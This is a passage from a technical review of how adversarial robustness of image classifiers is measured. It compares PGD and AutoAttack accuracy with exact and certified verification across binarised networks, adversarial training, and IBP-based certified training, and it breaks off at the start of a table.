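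The whole network thus becomes a set of counting rules about true-or-false statements. This suits a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. The solver guesses a value and works out what follows. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, the unit outputs 1 whatever c is. If the unit must output 0 and a is 1, then b must be 1 and c must be 0. When guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver records which ones conflict and never tries that combination again.

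Jia and Rinard modified an existing solver to handle counting rules directly, where earlier work had translated each rule into many simpler ones. They also rounded the pixels so coarsely that an attacker can move each pixel between at most two values. They trained the networks to be easy to solve by setting many weights to zero and penalising large thresholds. On a large adversarially trained MNIST network, the solver averaged 2,443 seconds per image without the threshold penalty and exceeded a one-hour limit on 65% of 40 test images. With the penalty, it averaged 0.005 seconds.

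In the main tests, the average time per image was always below a quarter of a second, and the solver timed out on at most 0.01% of images. An earlier exact verifier took 338 to 2,441 times as long on networks with the same architectures but ordinary weights. Binarised networks also avoid floating-point rounding errors, which can invalidate a proof about an ordinary network. But they are less accurate, and the CIFAR-10 networks classify only 35% to 47% of unaltered images correctly.

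### Why PGD has to guess the gradient

The output of a binarised unit jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient that PGD needs is zero almost everywhere. An attacker gets around this by running the real network forwards but treating each jump as a smooth curve when computing gradients.

The choice of curve affects how often the attack succeeds. Let r be a unit's scaled sum minus its threshold. A common choice gives a slope of 1 when r is between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. An attack that uses it gets no gradient through a unit at r = 1.2, even if a small perturbation would push that unit across the threshold. Jia and Rinard tried the slope 1 − tanh²(αr), which never reaches zero. With α = 1, it is 0.07 at r = 2. On one small network, this change with α = 1 raised PGD's success rate from 19.82% to 23.25%. They then tuned α to maximise the attack's success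 rate.

Two networks adversarially trained with different curves also ranked in opposite orders by PGD accuracy and exact robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with α = 1 had 24.98% accuracy under PGD and 14.70% exact robust accuracy, while the one trained with a tuned α had 24.69% and 20.08%. PGD attacked each network using the curve from its training, so the network with the worse curve also faced the weaker attack.

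### The reversal

Jia and Rinard trained a small and a large architecture for two budgets on each dataset (0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10). The table shows all eight networks tested at the smaller budget for their dataset, with PGD running for 100 steps. The verifier finished on every image, so the "exact" columns give true robust accuracy.

| Architecture, test budget | Trained for smaller budget: PGD | Exact | Trained for larger budget: PGD | Exact |
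|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, 0.1 | 93.47 | 89.29 | 91.74 | 90.24 |
| MNIST large, 0.1 | 95.47 | 91.68 | 94.82 | 93.71 |
| CIFAR-10 small, 2/255 | 33.70 | 26.13 | 33.88 | 32.18 |
| CIFAR-10 large, 2/255 | 38.22 | 30.49 | 32.45 | 31.20 |

Training for the larger budget raised true robust accuracy in all four rows, but accuracy under PGD fell in three of them. In the fourth, the small CIFAR-10 architecture, accuracy under PGD rose by 0.18 points and true robust accuracy rose by 6.05.

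Some of these differences are small, and each network comes from a single training run, so another run might not reproduce every reversal. The errors at larger test budgets are harder to dismiss. At 0.2 on MNIST, the large network trained for 0.1 is 0.37 points more accurate than its counterpart under PGD, but it is 13.2 points less robust. At 0.3, its accuracy under PGD is 6.3 points higher than that of the small network trained for 0.3, but it is 26.3 points less robust.

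Each dataset has four networks and three test budgets, which makes 36 pairs of networks to compare. PGD and exact verification agree on the order of 28 pairs and disagree on 8. They agree on all 12 CIFAR-10 pairs at 5/255 and 8/255, probably because the networks trained for 8/255 are so much more robust at those budgets that PGD's errors don't change the order.

This pattern closely resembles the one for Dathathri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, where certified accuracy also favoured networks trained for a larger budget. Better verifiers removed much of the advantage there, but here the advantage is real and does not show up under PGD.

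PGD is unusually weak against these networks. On the large MNIST network trained for a perturbation budget of 0.1, it missed about two thirds of the images vulnerable at that budget, compared with 11% on the small ReLU network that Tjeng and colleagues verified exactly at the same budget. The errors may therefore be smaller on ordinary networks, but several of their causes are the same.

### How PGD misses adversarial examples on ordinary networks

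#### The loss is already zero

PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If z is the score of the correct class and the other classes have scores zᵢ and probabilities pᵢ, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

(p − 1)∇z + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ.

When the network is very confident, p is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish. For example, if two classes have scores of 5 and 2 and the first is correct, its probability is 0.95 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying both scores by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but p then differs from 1 by only about e⁻³⁰⁰. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

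Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 defence whose robustness PGD with cross-entropy overestimates. The defence classifies 81.30% of unaltered images correctly and 79.67% under an improved version of that attack, but other attacks reduce its accuracy to 40.22%. As a remedy, they propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged.

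The problem also affects networks not designed to resist attacks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports 6.26% accuracy under PGD for a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network. Aiming the attack at the second most likely class, which keeps the loss large, cut accuracy to 0.10%.

#### Units switch during the step

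A ReLU passes a gradient only when its input is positive, so the gradient at the original image reflects only the units that are active there. A step can turn some of these off and others on. Similarly, max pooling keeps only the largest of several values, and a step can change which one is largest. In one network, Lee and Chandrakasan found that a single step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and 20.6% of the pooling units. They replaced both operations with smooth approximations when computing gradients, much as one has to do for a binarised network. Using these approximations in PGD usually changed accuracy only slightly, because PGD takes small steps.

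#### The steps are too few or the wrong size

With a fixed step, PGD can jump over an adversarial example. Suppose that the network is fooled only when a pixel is raised by 0.05 to 0.06, that the loss rises towards this range from both sides, and that the step is 0.04. Starting from 0.03, the pixel moves to 0.07, then back to 0.03, and keeps alternating between the two. A step of 0.02 would take it from 0.03 to 0.05, which fools the network.

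In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal and colleagues attacked an image of an eight from the MNIST test set with PGD, using 200 steps and 10 restarts at a budget of 0.1. Their network classified every result correctly, but a mixed-integer solver then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network classify the eight as a two. When they plotted the loss around the image, the adversarial example lay in a corner of the allowed region. They explain that unless the step size shrinks enough, projection makes PGD bounce between the edges without reaching the corner. The gradient also pointed elsewhere over much of the region, so smaller steps alone might not have helped.

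Running a gradient attack for too few steps can make one training method look better than another. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a CIFAR-10 network with steadily increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. After five PGD steps, its accuracy was 7.11%, against 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. After 100 steps, it too was below 0.1%, so the penalty had only made adversarial examples slower to find.

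#### The defence hides the gradient

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Any of the problems above can cause it, by design or by accident. A black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one is a warning sign, because the white-box attacker has more information. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a published accuracy of 52.4% under attack. Their improved PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 39.99%, and another gradient-based attack did not break a single image. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%.

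### Corrected attacks compared with verified bounds

Lee and Chandrakasan measured how much such corrections matter on four networks from certified training, for which mixed-integer verification gives tight lower bounds. They compared these bounds with accuracy under PGD before and after correcting for zero loss and non-differentiable units.

| Dataset and budget | Verified bound | PGD | Corrected PGD | Change | Remaining gap |
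|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40 | 54.96 | 54.09 | 0.87 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81 | 78.96 | 77.35 | 1.61 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80 | 51.76 | 51.18 | 0.58 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The corrections closed between 30% and 58% of each gap. The bound is exact for the network at 0.4, so the remaining 1.69 points are all adversarial examples that the corrected attack missed. Tjeng and colleagues' results show that the true figure for the network at 0.3 is at most 75.88%, so almost all of its remaining gap has the same cause.

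In other experiments, the corrections changed the conclusion. Making a network 16 times as wide appeared to raise its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack by 10.14 points, but the gain was only 0.41 points under the corrected attack. Pruning, which deletes small weights, seemed to lower accuracy under attack by more than 25 points in a network trained without weight decay and to raise it by 3.5 points in one trained with it. After correction, the loss was under 1 point and the gain under 0.4. Researchers who use attacks to decide whether width or sparsity improves robustness could therefore be measuring mainly how well the attack works.

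The correction affected adversarial training much less, lowering its accuracy under PGD from 65.58% to 64.82% at 4/255. This supports using PGD on ordinary adversarially trained networks, at least when the defences being compared differ by several points.

### One pair of defences, two orders

The ranking of defences under attack can also change with the perturbation budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy under an iterative attack similar to PGD, and adversarial training had 48.3%. TRADES was also ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255).

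The order of two networks can change with the perturbation budget even if every measurement is correct, because one may be truly robust on more images at 0.05 and the other on more at 0.15. In that case no single ranking holds at every budget, and a perfect verifier would find the same change. Dong and colleagues also found that the order changes with the number of attack steps. That change does involve an error, because there is only one true order at a fixed budget. If attacks with 10 and 100 steps give different rankings, at least one ranking is wrong.

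The type of attack can matter even more. At 8/255, an ensemble defence, which combines several networks, had 56.0% accuracy under a one-step attack, and a network from certified training had 36.6%. The iterative attack reduced these to 12.2% and 34.3%, so the ensemble went from 19 points ahead to 22 points behind.

### How AutoAttack reordered published defences

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because researchers were tuning attacks by hand, often badly. It consists of four attacks with fixed settings.

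- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best loss found has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point so far.
- A second run of Auto-PGD uses the DLR loss and aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification, again for nine target classes.
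- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic networks from published papers, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. The exception was a network originally tested with an attack using 200 steps and 180 restarts, for which AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported accuracy.

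The table compares rankings of the 25 CIFAR-10 defences tested at 8/255. Each row shows how closely the ranking by one set of accuracies matches the ranking under AutoAttack, over the 300 pairs of defences.

| Accuracies compared with AutoAttack | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Reported in the original papers | 96 | 0.36 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 116 | 0.23 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR and target classes | 3 | 0.98 |

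The defence with the highest reported accuracy, 68.7%, dropped to 36.45% and seventeenth place. It is one of five defences with reported accuracies between 57% and 69% that each lost at least 23 percentage points. These five account for 80 of the 96 discordant pairs. Among the other 20 defences, the reported and new orders agree fairly well, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83.

Careless testing does not fully explain the disagreement. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy adjusts its own step size and treats every network alike, yet it gives an even worse ranking than the original papers. It ranks one defence first, at 89.48% accuracy, but AutoAttack reduces that defence's accuracy to 0%. The choice of loss seems to matter more than the choice of step size. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53%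 under Auto-PGD with DLR.

These figures matter for the 2022 survey's claim because it counts PGD as a strong attack. If PGD with cross-entropy can disagree with a stronger attack on more than a third of pairs, certified accuracy cannot agree with both. But the survey's networks all had ordinary adversarial or certified training, and the errors are much smaller for such networks. For Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave an accuracy of 44.75% and AutoAttack gave 44.04%.

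A stronger attack can also settle a comparison that a weaker one left open. Among nine MNIST networks tested at 0.3, one from certified training had a verified accuracy of 93.32%. Four of the other eight had higher reported accuracies than that, so their ranking against it was unproven. AutoAttack brought all eight below 93%. The certified network is therefore provably the most robust of the nine on this test set, although another network had a higher reported accuracy under attack.

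### Attack reliability in 2025 and 2026

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many attack evaluations use unverified implementations, mismatched models or unequal computing budgets. They built AttackBench, which runs gradient-based attacks under identical conditions and ranks the implementations by how close they come to the best result. Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength, so accuracies from different papers may not be comparable even if the named attack is the same.

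Respected defences can mask gradients too. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), later researchers found masking in TRADES at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight that balances the two terms of its loss. The paper also describes inflated results for defences that clean up an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, which researchers had tested using a single random trial and flawed gradients. Knowing that a network was trained with TRADES, for example, is therefore not enough to conclude that PGD works well on it.

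A smooth loss curve may show that an attack has stabilised, but it is little help in judging which network is more robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of PGD on networks for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Adversarially trained networks with quite different accuracies under attack had similar loss curves and similarly stable gradient directions. The number of steps before a misclassification distinguished them better.

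#### Canaries placed in the training data

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) test whether an attack can correct errors that a network was trained to make, which neither certified accuracy nor accuracy under gradient attack measures. They relabel 1% of the training images, mostly ones that a reference network comes close to confusing, with the most likely wrong class. After training, the network gives many of these "canaries" the wrong label, as intended. They then use a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 to try to restore the original label. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent.

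| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 52.72 | 80.60 | 88.59 |
| Adversarial training | 51.31 | 67.40 | 91.10 |
| TRADES | 49.79 | 98.00 | 64.29 |

MART is a form of adversarial training that gives more weight to images the network misclassifies. The three defences are within 3 points of each other under the usual attack, but far apart on the canaries. TRADES has the lowest accuracy under attack but is the hardest to push back. Both rankings stay the same with 5% canaries.

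Jung and Szyller conclude that standard evaluation overlooks systematic weaknesses. This is fair for worst cases, but their results don't show that the attack accuracies are wrong. The canaries are deliberately mislabelled and come from near the boundary between two classes, so a small change is likely to restore the original label. Each defence also learned a different share of the canaries, so the last column compares the defences on different sets of images. The audit is better evidence about certificates, because no attack on a network trained with CROWN-IBP restored a canary's original label within the certified radius.

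#### What counts as a strong attack

AutoAttack is now the usual minimum test for a defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) runs a reduced version that leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and uses 2,500 test images, a quarter of the set. It acknowledges that this version misses some borderline images. That may be acceptable when defences differ by 10 points, but the sampling error alone with 2,500 images is about 2 points either way.

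Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, and passing it does not show that a defence is robust. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), current practice also calls for checking that attacks have converged and for running adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Adaptive attacks matter for binarised networks because three of AutoAttack's four components need gradients. To use those three, an attacker would first have to choose a smooth approximation to the binary units, and the results could depend heavily on that choice. The fourth, Square Attack, would run unchanged. For networks small enough to verify exactly, a complete verifier is a stronger test than any of these attacks.

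## Adversarial training compared with certified training

Many published tables list empirical defences beside networks from certified training. In these tables, attack accuracy and certified accuracy often give opposite orders because verifiers can prove little about the adversarially trained networks. The *CTBench* benchmark of Mao and colleagues covers two forms of adversarial training and six of certified training, each in five settings. This gives 60 pairs of one adversarially trained network and one network from certified training in the same setting, and the two measurements order the networks differently in 52 of them. When both networks come from certified training, the orders differ in 8 of 75 pairs.

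### Interval bound propagation

Most current certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic to every layer, computing a range for each output from the ranges of the inputs. If the input ranges have centres μ and radii r, a layer with weights W and biases b gives output ranges with centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then raises any negative end of a range to 0.

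In the two-pixel example used earlier for the triangle relaxation, p and q lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the margin is 0.25 − max(0, p + q) − max(0, p − q). Each hidden unit's input has centre 0 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so its output lies between 0 and 0.2. IBP's lower bound on the margin is therefore 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. The true minimum is 0.05, so the image is safe, but IBP cannot certify it.

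IBP training uses this bound in the loss instead of the real margin. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.58 on the unchanged image, 0.67 at the true worst case and 0.77 at the IBP bound. The loss in adversarial training cannot exceed 0.67 here. IBP training uses the loss of 0.77, so it also penalises the looseness of the bound.

Training can reduce that looseness in several ways. Halving the hidden layer's weights would raise the bound to 0.05, which is enough to certify the image. A bias of −0.2 on each hidden unit would switch both units off throughout the allowed region, making the bound exact. Changes like these make a network easy to verify but less able to tell images apart. In *CTBench*, the IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classifies 67.49% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 88.67% for the network trained with PGD.

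In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that a training step using the IBP bound takes twice as much compute as an ordinary step, while a step of adversarial training with a 10-step attack takes eleven times as much.

### CROWN-IBP and the blended losses

CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden units with intervals and the final margin with CROWN's backward pass. In the example, this improves the bound on the margin from −0.15 to −0.05, which is also the bound from the triangle relaxation.

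In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović and Balunović (2021) found that training with loose interval bounds often gives higher certified robustness than training with tighter relaxations. Their explanation is that tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous or too sensitive, which makes it harder to minimise.

Newer methods keep the intervals and mix in an attack. MTL-IBP minimises

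(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss,

with α between 0 and 1. SABR runs an attack first and then propagates intervals through only a small box around the point it found. In the example, the worst point is p = 0.1, q = 0. A box with a fifth of the full radius, shifted to stay inside the allowed region, has p between 0.06 and 0.1 and q between −0.02 and 0.02. Each hidden output is then at most 0.12, and the bound on the margin is 0.01, much closer to the true 0.05. TAPS applies intervals to the first part of the network and an attack to the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

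None of these blended losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. SABR's loss, for instance, does not cover anything outside its box. The certificates are still valid because a separate verifier produces them after training.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with distillation. It trains a "student" network so that its output on an attacked image matches the output of an adversarially trained "teacher" on the original image. CC-DIST, a related method, matches the networks' internal features instead.

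### A penalty on unstable units

If training can make a network easier to verify, certified accuracy could rise with little change in robustness. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, ran an experiment that comes close to isolating this effect. They took adversarially trained networks and added a penalty on unstable ReLUs. For a unit whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is

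−tanh(1 + u·l).

The product u·l is negative exactly when the unit is unstable. A stable unit with a range from 0.2 to 1.2 contributes −0.85 to the sum, a slightly unstable one with a range from −0.4 to 0.6 contributes −0.64, and one with a range from −2 to 3 contributes almost +1. Minimising the sum therefore pushes both ends of each range towards the same sign.

The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty. PGD ran for 40 steps, and Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier ran for up to 120 seconds per image. The "search" columns give the share of images for which the verifier found no adversarial example, including images on which it timed out.

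| Setting | No penalty: PGD | Search | Certified | Penalty: PGD | Search | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.12 | 94.45 | 91.58 | 95.13 | 94.38 | 94.33 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14 | 90.71 | 86.45 | 93.14 | 89.98 | 89.79 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.64 | 83.83 | 77.99 | 92.05 | 81.70 | 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.58 | 50.23 | 45.53 | 49.92 | 47.79 | 45.93 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.28 | 33.46 | 7.09 | 26.78 | 22.74 | 20.27 |

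On MNIST, the penalty raised certified accuracy by about 3 points and barely changed accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it nearly tripled certified accuracy but lowered accuracy under PGD by 4.5 points and accuracy on unaltered images by 10.

The networks without the stability penalty had already been modified in several ways to make them easier to verify. On MNIST at 0.1, plain adversarial training gave a certified accuracy of only 19%, measured on 100 images with a limit of one hour per image. Adding an ℓ1 penalty on the weights raised this to 82.17%, pruning small weights raised it to 89.13%, and removing rarely used ReLUs raised it to 91.58%. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 95.0% and 95.4% throughout. Certified accuracy rose by about 75 points from the plain network to the one with the stability penalty, which is enough to place the same basic defence first or last in most tables.

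The penalty may also have changed true robust accuracy, but the figures are not enough to tell whether it rose or fell. If the lower of the two attack figures is taken as the upper bound, the penalised network's interval lies inside the unpenalised network's in all five settings. On MNIST at 0.1, the penalised network's true figure is between 94.33% and 94.38%, and the unpenalised network would have to be safe on about 280 of its 287 undecided images to match it. At 0.3, PGD accuracy is 0.4 points higher for the penalised network, but this doesn't show which network is more robust, because the verifier's search found that PGD overstated the accuracy of both by at least 7 points.

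None of the five pairs is resolved. MNIST at 0.1 comes closest, with the penalised network's certified accuracy 0.12 percentage points (12 of 10,000 images) below the other network's accuracy after the search.

Certified training can also suit a network to one verifier and not to another. Xiao and colleagues cite two certified training methods, each with its own verifier. Each verifier certified less than 10% of the images on the network trained for the other.

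### Which family is more robust under attack

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with four certified methods, including IBP and CROWN-IBP, under a strong version of AutoAttack. Adversarial training did better in five of their six settings, the exception being MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Its lead over the best certified method reached 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on TinyImageNet, and was 6 points on MNIST in the ℓ2 norm. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* also reports lower accuracy, robustness and fairness for certified defences.

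Adversarially trained networks could score higher under attack simply because attacks miss more of their adversarial examples. De Bartolomeis and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test by restricting the attacker to a fixed set of random directions, so that a search along each line finds the worst case exactly. Certified training still had up to 5 points more robust error than adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and up to 45 points more on synthetic data consisting of two concentric spheres, so missed adversarial examples don't explain its whole deficit.

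De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that certified training's deficit is larger when the perturbation budget is larger, when the allowed perturbations align more closely with the shortest path to another class, and when the classes are closer together. All three factors are associated with more unstable units during training, which loosen the bounds. The researchers suggest that the loose bounds cause the deficit, but they could not vary the number of unstable units while holding everything else fixed.

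Their certified methods all predate the blended losses, which have since closed much of the gap. The next table gives accuracy under attack in *CTBench*. EDAC is a variant of adversarial training designed to generalise better to new images.

| Setting | PGD training | EDAC | IBP | Best of six certified methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.95 | 98.27 | 98.58 (TAPS) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 95.02 | 94.30 | 94.66 (TAPS) |
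| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 72.42 | 56.10 | 67.69 (MTL-IBP) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.93 | 42.48 | 35.48 | 36.11 (SABR) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 33.16 | 19.84 | 28.49 (MTL-IBP) |

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, IBP trails adversarial training by 16 points, and MTL-IBP trails it by less than 5. Adversarial training also leads on MNIST at 0.1, but De Bartolomeis and colleagues found the reverse at the same budget, so the order on MNIST seems to depend on the architecture or the training settings.

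Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, but on the certified ones they used PGD together with the search for adversarial examples in their verifier, MN-BaB, a combination they judge slightly stronger on such networks. Certified networks also have fewer units that switch within the allowed region (on MNIST at 0.1, IBP has about a third as many as EDAC), which should make gradient attacks on them more reliable. Both differences would make adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, though probably not by 16 points.

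The corresponding table of certified accuracy gives almost no information about adversarial training. Mao and colleagues give both methods a certified accuracy of about 0 in every setting, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ten images is a very small sample, and a network with IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, 19.82%, would fail on all ten about 11% of the time if they were chosen at random. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where certified training reaches much higher certified accuracy, ten failures are better evidence of a real difference.

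#### Cases where certified training wins

On MNIST at 0.3, three of the certified networks in *CTBench* have certified accuracies of 93.90% or 93.95%, above the PGD-trained network's 93.83% accuracy under attack. They are therefore provably more robust on the test set, though by only 7 to 12 images. Melis and colleagues used the same PGD-trained network as the teacher for AD-CERT, and the student, with a certified accuracy of 93.98%, is also provably more robust than its teacher. EDAC still had the highest accuracy under attack.

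De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) report a clearer exception in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbation budgets, pure IBP training had higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training with 10-step PGD. The networks were shallower and the training schedules longer than is usual in work on fast adversarial training.

However, long schedules can hurt adversarial training. At 8/255, *CTBench* trained its PGD network for 240 passes over the data with the Adam optimiser, and it reached 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. Melis and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD for only 30 passes, using a different optimiser and learning rate, and reached 42.55%. Against that result, SABR trails PGD training by 6.4 points instead of leading by 0.2. A better schedule might similarly change De Palma and colleagues' comparison, although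 they used other architectures and settings. Their result shows that certified training can match or beat adversarial training under attack, but the ranking is not very informative unless the schedule suits both methods.

Adversarial training can also have some of the same effect on a network as certified training. De Palma and colleagues found that adversarial training with more attack steps produces a smaller IBP loss, even though it does not explicitly minimise that loss. With 5 or 10 steps, the IBP loss also falls as the training budget grows. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a larger training budget narrows the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy.

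### Agreement among certified training methods

In tables that contain only certified training methods, certified accuracy and accuracy under gradient attack usually rank a pair of methods in the same order. The counts below cover the 15 pairs among the six certified methods in each *CTBench* setting.

| Setting | Concordant / discordant / tied | Tau | Resolved pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 13 |
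| MNIST, 0.3 | 9 / 5 / 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12 / 3 / 0 | 0.60 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 14 |

Across all five settings, the certificates prove the order of 44 pairs. Of the other 31, the two measures rank 22 in the same order and 8 in opposite orders, and 1 is tied, so they agree fairly well even where they could have disagreed. The attack figures are not fully independent of the certified ones, because MN-BaB supplied part of the attack search.

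The two rankings disagree where the networks have nearly equal accuracy under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, the six networks' accuracies under attack lie within 0.37 points of one another, while the gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy ranges from 0.39 to 0.78 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this gap varies more, from 0.1 to 3.3 points, but the accuracies under attack are spread over almost 12 points.

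Chance in training could also account for some of the small differences. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five of the six methods have certified accuracies within 0.3 points of one another. Melis and colleagues trained one of the five, MTL-IBP, with three random seeds and found that its certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A single run therefore can't reliably rank those five methods on either measurement.

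#### Three methods that learn from a teacher

Certified accuracy and accuracy under gradient attack may rank certified training methods differently. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST and with RSLAD-CERT, a variant of AD-CERT that also matches the teacher on unaltered images. All three used the same teacher, training pipeline and verifier.

| Setting | AD-CERT: attack, certified | RSLAD-CERT: attack, certified | CC-DIST: attack, certified |
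|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.38, 65.20 | 68.27, 64.36 | 69.97, 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.46, 35.60 | 36.50, 35.19 | 35.69, 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.68, 27.68 | 30.90, 27.14 | 32.66, 23.57 |

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack rank six of the nine pairs of defences in opposite orders, and on TinyImageNet the whole ranking reverses. CC-DIST has the highest accuracy under attack in two settings and the lowest certified accuracy in all three. The gap between its two accuracies is about 10 points at 2/255 and 9 on TinyImageNet, roughly three times the gap for AD-CERT.

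Part of this gap comes from the settings, because Melis and colleagues ran CC-DIST with the hyperparameters they had chosen for AD-CERT. They quote a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255 from CC-DIST's original publication, almost 5 points higher than in their own run. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and they cite the teacher as the main difference between the two set-ups.

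The disagreement nearly disappears at 8/255, where Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with four teachers each. Attack accuracy and certified accuracy order 27 of the 28 pairs among these eight networks the same way, for a tau of 0.93. A likely reason is the weight on the IBP loss, which was 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. A heavier weight keeps every network easy to verify, so the gap between the two accuracies has little room to vary across networks.

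Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can rank two networks trained by the same method in opposite orders when the networks differ only in the weight α. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight values of α. As α fell, accuracy under attack kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. The two measures therefore give opposite rankings of the networks trained with α below the value where certified accuracy peaked.

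### One configuration per method

A researcher who reports a single network per method has chosen one point on that curve. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that this choice can determine which method appears better. Some researchers tune for certified accuracy alone and others for the sum of certified and clean accuracy, and most don't say what they tuned for.

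Kaulen and colleagues compare Pareto fronts instead. A method's Pareto front is the set of its configurations that no other configuration beats on both clean accuracy and certified accuracy. To find each front, they ran an automated search over learning rates, schedules, training budgets and loss weights, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. They used incomplete verifiers that need little compute during the search, then checked the best configurations with α,β-CROWN.

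On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, *CTBench* reports higher clean and certified accuracy for MTL-IBP (78.82% and 64.41%) than for SABR (77.86% and 63.61%). Kaulen and colleagues found a SABR configuration (81.96% and 64.11%) that beats one of their MTL-IBP configurations (79.95% and 63.99%) on both measures. Across the whole Pareto front, SABR tends to do better when clean accuracy matters most, while MTL-IBP has slightly higher certified accuracy.

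The next table shows how each method's certified accuracy changed from its value in *CTBench* to its value in the better of the two configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list.

| Setting | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
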